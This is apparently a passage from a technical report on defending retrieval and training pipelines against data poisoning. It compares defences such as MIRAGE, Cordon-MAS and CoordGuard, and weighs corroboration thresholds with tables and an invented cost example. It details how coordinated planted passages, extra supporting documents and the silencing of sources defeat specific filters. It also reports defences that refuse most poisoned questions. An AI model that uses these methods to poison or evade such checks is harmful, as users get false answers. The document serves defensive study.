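A passage may be right about most of the facts in a long answer but wrong about others, so *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences instead of whole passages. It treats each sentence as a claim and uses a model to check whether claims from different passages support or contradict one another. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims.

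Each claim c then gets a score

s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α · trust(c) + β · r(c)

where n(c) is the number of claims that support it, trust(c) is a rough rating of the website, and r(c) measures how well the passage matched the question. The constants α and β keep the last two terms secondary. The logarithm means that each additional supporting claim adds less than the one before. The system looks for the set of claims S with the highest total of

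F(S) = Σ s(c) + Σ (support − contradiction)

where the second sum covers all linked pairs in the set. It does this by removing claims one at a time whenever the total would rise.

The system lets the model use the remaining claims only if few of them conflict and they come from enough different web domains. Otherwise, the model ignores the search results and answers from memory.

GPT-4o-mini's average factual score over four sets of questions was 85.3 with clean passages. It fell to 53.9 when half the passages were false, and MIRAGE raised it to 83.4. When all the passages were false, MIRAGE raised the score from 39.9 to 78.0. The model scored 75.9 without any documents, so most of that gain came from ignoring the passages. Ignoring them wouldn't help with questions about a supplier's cash flow or yesterday's news, which the model couldn't have learned in training. MIRAGE also discarded the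 search results for 12.8% of questions when every passage was clean.

The false passages in this test were easier to recognise than a planned attack would be. A language model introduced errors into each passage separately, and as a result many of them contradicted one another. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods could look trustworthy. Counting web domains would not stop the Pravda network either, because its sites use many domains.

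Telling a model to look for contradictions is much less effective than removing suspicious text before the model reads it. In *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), such an instruction reduced the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes repeated the claim even after noting the contradiction in its reasoning.

In their own system, one model reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, and another writes the answer without ever seeing the original text. Between the two, an auditing step gives each claim a risk score

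R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a score above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the system rejects it. If the attacker plants a second document that raises S to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

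Across five question sets, this system reduced the attack's success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. But the system answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. Most attacks in this test used one planted document. When several planted documents supported one another, they got past the audit 70.3% of the time.

### When the planted passages agree with one another

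Li, Guo and Xu tested what happens to voting when several planted passages reach the model. In their setup, with short answers and five passages, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG always chose the same answer. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time when one planted passage reached the top five, 51.9% with two, and 59.1% with three. Three planted passages can win because they are a majority of the five, and two can win because honest passages often don't agree on an answer. If one honest passage gives 1932 for the bridge and the other two only discuss its design, the planted year wins by two votes to one. This doesn't contradict the proof for ReliabilityRAG, which assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are planted.

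Their own defence, CoordGuard, treats agreement as a warning sign. For each pair of passages i and j, it calculates

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where Sᵢⱼ is how similar the two passages are in meaning, and sᵢ and sⱼ are how closely each matches the question. The system links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question, which produces groups of passages that are both similar and relevant. It then removes the group that scores highest for similarity, relevance and size. Because it compares meaning, it can catch reworded copies that a word-overlap filter would miss, such as those in Lee and Kim's tests.

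The table gives the results for all cases in which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

| Method | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Gives the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 15.5% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Documents, no defence | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 14.9% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
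| CoordGuard, removing only high-scoring groups | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

Voting reduced the attack's success rate by only 6.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 11.2 points when there was no attack. Always removing the suspicious group nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. This method's results are close to those of a model given no documents, which is unsurprising because it removed about half the passages from most questions, attacked or not.

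Even when a defense blocks the attacker's answer, the system can still give another wrong one. Among questions where the attack had worked, always removing the group produced the correct answer 21% of the time and a different wrong answer 61% of the time.

The version in the last row of the table looks like the better compromise. It kept almost all the accuracy, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. The builder measures scores on ordinary questions and removes a group only if it scores above most of those. This version also used a different model to measure similarity, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows.

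CoordGuard is also weakest against a lone planted passage, which has nothing to form a group with. In the experiment that varied only the number of planted passages, always removing a group left the attack's success rate at 21.3% with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. CoordGuard therefore does among its best at the number of planted passages where voting does worst. A builder can't use this to choose between the two methods, though, because nobody knows in advance how many passages will be planted.

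### Why honest agreement looks like coordination

Planted passages have to match the question and support the same answer, but accurate, relevant passages do both as well. Three accurate accounts of the bridge's opening will all mention the bridge, the ceremony and the year 1932, so they will be very similar in meaning. A filter that measures only similarity can't distinguish them from a group of planted passages.

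Li, Guo and Xu found that this was the main reason for the lost accuracy. In 80% of the unattacked questions where CoordGuard did harm, all the evidence for the right answer came from a single source, and CoordGuard had removed exactly those passages. Near-identical copies accounted for only 1% of the harm, so deleting duplicates first would hardly help. The loss also depended on the kind of question, and was only 1.6 points on a collection whose questions usually require facts from two articles.

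The two kinds of agreement overlap too much for a better threshold to separate them. When an attacked question was paired with an ordinary one, the attacked question had the higher score 66% to 74% of the time (chance is 50%), depending on the model used to compare meanings.

Qazi and colleagues built a filter on the opposite assumption, that honest passages form a close group and planted ones fall outside it. It caught 70% to 86% of planted sentences in a fact-checking system. In those tests, planted text filled at most about a third of the search results on average, so honest sentences usually formed the largest group. When Li, Guo and Xu tested a different filter that keeps the most consistent group of passages, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time because the planted passages were often the most consistent group.

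A system can recover some of the lost accuracy by replacing the removed passages with others from further down the search results. For questions where the attack had originally worked, this raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 40%. Replacing passages is safe only if those lower results are clean. When the researchers deliberately put the planted passages among the replacements, the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time.

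Knowing who controls each source can help a system distinguish cases that look the same by similarity alone. The system can count three agreeing passages from one owner as one vote but still keep them, so the model can use them when nothing else is available. The builder has to trace the owners in advance, though, because there isn't time to do it while a user waits.

### Checking values against an authoritative table

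For facts such as drug doses or building dimensions, a system can compare the retrieved value with a fixed table taken from an official text. The table might list 1,000 millimetres as the minimum width for a certain stair. If a retrieved passage gives the minimum as 800, the system can reject it no matter how many other passages agree, so planting more pages doesn't help the attacker.

Yingyan He built such a table from the UK government's building guidance and used it to check a knowledge graph that the assistant had generated from its documents. The assistant also excluded text from any document that was not on an approved list and checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Yingyan He tested every combination of these three defences, but they affected one another so strongly that the results don't show how much the table contributed by itself.

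Six of the seven combinations met the target for reducing successful attacks. However, every combination that included the evidence check did so by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the check never detected a contradiction, only a failure to confirm the answer. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the refusal rate.

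The approved list barely reduced accuracy in the main setup, but lowered it by 32 points in a variant that handled the graph differently. The assistant also wrote descriptions of people, objects and rules into its graph without recording which document they came from, so text from an excluded document could still reach the model through them. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, its wording reached the model this way in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured, and planted text also got through in these descriptions.

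The builder therefore has to check documents before the system adds them to its graph, not just when it retrieves them. The builder also can't rely on the assistant to decide whether an official amendment is real, because in one test the assistant repeated fabricated amendment notices in all 18 answers. Someone still has to add real amendments to the table promptly, or it will go out of date.

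## Weighing the cost of requiring several independent sources

Anyone who cross-checks data, whether before training or when a system answers a question, has to decide how many independent sources to require before accepting a claim. This number is the corroboration threshold, k. Raising k from 1 to 2 forces an attacker to corrupt two independently controlled sources instead of one, but it also excludes every true claim that only one source reports. The best k therefore depends on how many true claims have several sources and how much harm a false claim would do.

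### How many claims have a second source

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes facts on the web as roughly following Zipf's law, under which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. In the simplest version of the law, the r-th most common fact appears in C/r sources, where C is a constant. If each fact must have at least k sources, only the C/k most common facts qualify. Requiring two sources instead of one therefore halves the number of usable facts, and requiring three leaves a third of them.

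Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, extracted 1.6 billion facts, such as Tom Cruise's date of birth, from more than a billion web pages. They found 51% of the facts on only one page, so requiring two pages (k = 2) would have kept 49%. The share with two independent sources must have been lower, because some pages copy others.

Facts from many pages were more likely to be right. But nearly 30% of the facts found on only one page were right, about the same as in the whole collection. Most of the errors came from the extraction software. In a sample of 25 false facts, only one was an error on the page itself. So having only one source was weak evidence that a fact was false, at least when nobody was attacking.

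In *An Analysis of Structured Data on the Web* (2012), Dalvi, Machanavajjhala and Pang, all at Yahoo, measured how many websites a builder would need to get several sources for each item. Their measure, k-coverage, is the share of items that appear on at least k of the chosen sites. They searched Yahoo's copy of the web for details of businesses and books already on file. The table shows some of the results for restaurants.

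| Detail | Sources required (k) | Largest sites needed | Restaurants covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone number | 1 | 10 | About 93% |
| Phone number | 5 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Homepage | 1 | At least 10,000 | 95% |
| Review | 1 | More than 1,000 | 90% |
| Review | 2 | More than 5,000 | 90% |

Choosing sites for variety instead of size hardly improved coverage of homepages. The figures are old and probably overstate how easy corroboration is, because the researchers counted every site that repeated a phone number, including any that had copied it from the same directory.

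### When another source costs more than it adds

Extra sources can also make the results worse. *Less is More*, by Dong, Saha and Srivastava, studied 894 online bookstores that together listed 1,265 computer science books in 2007. The two largest stores covered 96% of the books, and the ten largest covered 1,250. Finding the last 15 took another 527 stores.

They then used a majority vote to find the right authors for 100 of the books, adding the most accurate stores first. The number of correct author lists peaked at 93 with 583 stores and fell to 78 with all 894. Giving more weight to accurate stores raised the result for all 894 only to 80. A builder who adds sources until every claim has enough sources may therefore be adding mostly errors.

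Their solution is to choose the set of sources S that maximises

profit(S) = gain(S) − cost(S)

When each correct author list was worth 1 and each store cost 0.1 to include, a search program chose 26 stores, which it expected to give 97 correct lists, for a profit of 94.4. Adding stores in order of accuracy and stopping at the best point gave a profit of 32.2. When each store cost 1, the program chose seven.

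Stopping as soon as a new source adds little doesn't always work. In the bookstore data, the accuracy-weighted vote barely improved as about 300 stores were added, then rose sharply, from 65 correct lists with 520 stores to 81 with 526. The program also requires each source's accuracy as an input, and it wasn't designed to resist attackers. Relying on 26 sources instead of 894 makes each one a more valuable target.

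More recent methods choose sources by how much they improve the trained model. *SourceSplice* (2025) adds sources gradually according to their contribution, since a source that is useful alongside one set may be redundant alongside another. A follow-up, *Scalable Goal-Oriented Source Selection* (Singh and Pradhan, 2026), got results on two real tasks that were 2% to 5% better than with all the available tables. Its method also reduced the computation needed to evaluate models by up to 95%.

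### Delay, money, computing and refusals

Requiring several independent sources makes a system slower to accept news. Suppose a local reporter describes an explosion at 9:00 and the next reporter reaches the scene at noon. A system with k = 2 has to wait three hours to accept the report, even if a dozen websites reprint it by 9:30. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement have a similar problem, which is probably why the one Hwang and colleagues tested underrated a breaking-news account. Delay matters less for a training set, which takes months to build.

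Additional sources may also cost money. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* describes a scheme that pays website owners when their content appears in a chatbot's answer. If such schemes spread, an answer that cites three sources could require three payments. Some sources are available only to certain AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found news outlets that blocked the popular AI crawlers except for one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement.

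Checking that the sources are independent takes the most computation. A billion pages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues ruled out methods that compare sources in pairs because they would take too much computation on their data. As a result, their system sometimes counted repetition as confirmation. Accuracy dropped sharply among facts found on 1,000 to 1,100 pages, mainly because one program had made the same mistake on many of those pages.

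A deployed system with a strict threshold also has to refuse more questions or answer them from memory. Yu and colleagues' auditing system, for example, left many questions unanswered even without an attack.

### Who loses most

Requiring several independent sources excludes more material in small languages than in large ones because small languages have fewer sources. *FactNet* (2026), a database of facts with evidence from Wikipedia, covers 316 languages, but its evidence is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over a few dozen. A builder can look for confirmation in a larger language, but a translation of the same article doesn't count as a second source.

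Local news has a similar problem, because in many places a claim about the school board or the hospital will have one source at most. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 238 US counties have no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. In *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026), Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News analysed 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026. They found no local health coverage in 76% of counties and no education articles that named a local community in 77%.

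A new research result also usually has only one source until somebody repeats the work. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied what such rare facts contribute to a model. They call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a "monofact".

In one experiment, researchers trained two language models to propose chemical formulas. A monofact here was an example whose combination of elements appeared nowhere else in the training set. They varied the share of monofacts from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same, then tested whether the models could propose the exact formulas of materials that entered a public database after the training data was collected. Both models made more of these discoveries as the share of monofacts rose. The same happened in a second field, DNA sequence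 design.

The explanation is that a dataset full of one-off facts suggests that many more remain unseen, so a model trained on it gives more probability to statements it has never encountered. Some of these are true and some are false. In a test on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, false proposals increased along with discoveries. The researchers proved that, with high probability and under certain assumptions,

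discovery ≤ β(μ + calibration error + sampling error)

Here discovery is the expected probability that the model gives to true statements it hasn't seen, μ is the share of monofacts, and β is the highest chance that any plausible unseen statement is true. Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies.

A rule that removed every monofact would make μ zero, so a well-calibrated model could discover little. The rule might also make the model invent fewer falsehoods. But the experiment doesn't measure what would be lost by setting k = 2, because a chemical combination that appears once in a dataset isn't the same as a claim with one source. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers repeated the second stage of training three or five times on the same data.

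The last group is lone witnesses who are right, such as the first doctor to notice a side effect. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions that allow an AI checker only two verdicts, real or misinformation. If the checker finds no corroboration for a document's main figure, it has to choose misinformation, so an accurate measurement that nobody has repeated would get the same verdict as an invented one. A checker needs at least a third verdict, "unconfirmed".

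Exempting these groups from the threshold isn't safe either, because obscure subjects are also the easiest to poison.

### The shrinking supply of open web data

A builder can discard half the available text only if the rest is enough. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If requiring two sources (k = 2) removed half the text, the remaining 150 trillion tokens would still be inside that interval, so the rule would matter less than the uncertainty about how much text exists.

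Websites are also withdrawing their text, most of them through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an audit of three training datasets in which these restrictions covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. For the most actively maintained websites, the share was more than a quarter.

Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies, rather than choices by site owners, accounted for 15% to 78% of the refusals. The true rates are somewhat higher, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block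 its crawler. In Slovakia, such lists miss about a third of the refusals.

Popular sites and news sites block crawlers much more often. The figures below are for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The figure for the top million sites comes from a 2025 study that Lawenda cites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the top 10,000 sites, and Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* covers leading news sites in the US and UK. The other two rows come from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025).

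| Websites | Share that block GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top 10,000 | 16.8% |
| Reputable news sites | Over 50% |
| 100 leading news sites | 62% |
| Misinformation sites | Under 5% |

The last row matters most for cross-checking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10%.

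Suppose three reputable sites report a true story, three misinformation sites report a false one, and each site decides separately whether to block a crawler. If each reputable site has a 50% chance of blocking it and each misinformation site has a 5% chance, the crawler can read at least two sources for the true story 50% of the time and at least two for the false story 99% of the time. A builder who requires two sources (k = 2) without checking that they are independent could therefore favour the false story.

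Blocking is likely to increase. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, has by default blocked crawlers from pages with advertisements if they collect training data or act for AI agents. According to Engadget, the default applies to new websites and to free accounts whose owners didn't opt out. Search crawlers are still allowed. Some crawlers serve both search and AI, and in *Have it both ways* (2026), Cloudflare announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site stay in search results while refusing training.

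A website can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch certain pages, but crawlers can ignore the request. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached pages that European websites had disallowed. A builder who respects these requests will have fewer sources for cross-checking than one who ignores them.

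### How an attacker can block a true claim

A strict threshold gives attackers another option, which is to keep a true claim out. Suppose m independent sources report the claim and the builder requires k of them. To plant a false claim, an attacker has to corrupt k sources. To block the true one, the attacker only has to silence m − k + 1, because that leaves k − 1. For a claim with three sources, the numbers are:

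| Threshold | Sources to corrupt to plant a false claim | Sources to silence to block a true claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k = 3 | 3 | 1 |

The number of sources an attacker must corrupt to plant a false claim and the number they must silence to block a true one always add up to m + 1, so raising k by one adds one to the first number and takes one from the second. An attacker might silence a source by threatening to sue, buying the website or knocking it offline. They could also use the Wikipedia timing attack to remove a true sentence just before a snapshot instead of adding a false one.

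Contradicting a claim can be even easier. If the builder rejects any claim that sources dispute, one hostile page is enough to block it, whatever k is. A manufacturer could use this to keep a safety warning out of a chatbot's answers, even if the page convinced no one.

With majority voting, an attack needs more hostile sources to succeed, but weak sources can outvote a good one even without an attacker. Dong, Saha and Srivastava give an example with three independent sources and questions that have two possible answers. One source is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, so the builder would do better to use the best source alone.

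Filters that treat agreement as a sign of coordination have the opposite weakness. An attacker could make a filter such as CoordGuard remove an accurate passage by posting many paraphrases of it.

Builders can make it harder to block a claim by applying the same independence checks to contradictions as to confirmations, so that ten pages from one owner count as one objection. They can also keep dated copies of their sources, so that if a page disappears, its earlier report still counts until someone finds out why. Claims that suddenly lose their support should go to a person for review instead of being dropped automatically.

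### Choosing k: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A builder has 10,000 claims, of which 1% (100) are poisoned. Of the 9,900 true claims, all have at least one source, 55% have at least two and 30% have at least three. Each further source the builder consults confirms a poisoned claim 5% of the time. A true claim is worth 1, and accepting a false one costs c. The net value of a threshold is

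value(k) = 9,900 × s(k) − 100 × 0.05^(k−1) × c

where s(k) is the share of true claims with at least k sources. For k = 2 and c = 200, this is 9,900 × 0.55 − 100 × 0.05 × 200, or 5,445 − 1,000 = 4,445.

| Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Value if c = 20 | Value if c = 200 | Value if c = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 9,900 | 100 | **7,900** | −10,100 | −190,100 |
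| k = 2 | 5,445 | 5 | 5,345 | **4,445** | −4,555 |
| k = 3 | 2,970 | 0.25 | 2,965 | 2,920 | **2,470** |

The best choice changes from k = 1 to k = 2 when c reaches about 47, and from k = 2 to k = 3 at about 521. When c is above 11,880, even k = 3 produces a net loss, and the builder should accept nothing without a human check. If only 0.1% of claims were poisoned, the change from k = 1 to k = 2 would come at about 473 instead of 47. Estimating the share of poisoned claims therefore matters as much as estimating the harm.

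So far, the sources fail separately. Now suppose that with probability q, whatever corrupted the first source of a poisoned claim also corrupted all the others. The number of false claims accepted becomes

100 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.05^(k−1)]

| Chance of shared corruption (q) | k = 2, c = 200 | k = 3, c = 200 | k = 2, c = 2,000 | k = 3, c = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4,445 | 2,920 | −4,555 | 2,470 |
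| 1% | 4,255 | 2,721 | −6,455 | 475 |
| 10% | 2,545 | 925 | −23,555 | −17,480 |
| 100% | −14,555 | −17,030 | −194,555 | −197,030 |

A 1% chance of shared corruption removes most of the value of k = 3 when c is highest. At 10%, requiring a third source is never the best choice, because it beats requiring two only when c is above about 579, where both thresholds lose value. At 100%, as when one attacker controls all the sources that confirm a false claim, the threshold stops no poison and only discards true claims, so k = 1 is better than k = 2 for every c.

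Stricter independence checks can therefore be worth more than a higher k. Suppose q is 10% and c is 200, which makes k = 2 worth 2,545. If stricter checks reduced q to zero but also cut the share of claims with two acceptable sources from 55% to 40%, k = 2 would be worth 3,960 − 1,000 = 2,960.

The formula assumes that each false claim does damage independently of the others, so it doesn't apply to backdoors, which need a minimum number of poisoned documents to work.

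### Rules that cost less

A builder can require more sources for some claims than for others. Suppose the harm from a false claim is 200 for a tenth of the claims in the example, such as drug doses, and 20 for the rest. If sources are independent, requiring one source for every claim is worth 6,100, and requiring two for every claim is worth 5,255. Requiring a second source only for the high-stakes tenth is worth 7,555, and the builder has to cross-check only 1,000 claims. The main risk is that an attacker disguises a high-stakes claim, for example by putting a drug dose in a short story.

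Another option is to keep unconfirmed claims but give them less weight in training. This is the best choice only if the lower weight reduces the harm more than the benefit, as it might for a backdoor that needs a minimum amount of poison. In the example, k = 2 rejects 4,455 true claims and 95 false ones, which together are worth 4,455 − 95c. If halving their weight halves both the benefit and the harm, the builder does better to keep them at full weight when c is below 47 and to discard them when it is above.

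Weights are more useful when they reflect more than the number of sources. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes a Google system that used both the number of pages and the number of extraction programs supporting a fact to decide whether to accept it. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues gave each fact a probability of being true instead of accepting or rejecting it. They found that 94% of the facts rated above 0.9 were right, but so were 20% of those rated below 0.1, so discarding the lowest-rated facts would have lost some true ones. They suggest using the highest-rated facts directly and checking the ones in the middle.

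The builder can also accept a claim and label how well it is sourced. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for AI research agents, marks whether each answer has sources that agree, sources that disagree, or only one source. *DUET* (2026) instructs its research agents to say plainly when only one page they retrieved supports a figure.

Suppose a label halves the value of an unconfirmed true claim, because readers hesitate to use it, but prevents 90% of the harm from a false one. The unconfirmed claims in the example are then worth 2,228 − 9.5c. Labelling them gives a higher total than either k = 1 or k = 2 when c is between about 26 and 234. At c = 200, labelling raises the total from 4,445 with k = 2 to about 4,773.

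Whether labels prevent that much harm depends on which model reads them, since the smaller models that Metales and colleagues tested ignored a note about reprints. Labels are also easier to use in retrieval, where a deployed system can show the label next to the claim, than in training, where a model may retain the claim but not the label.
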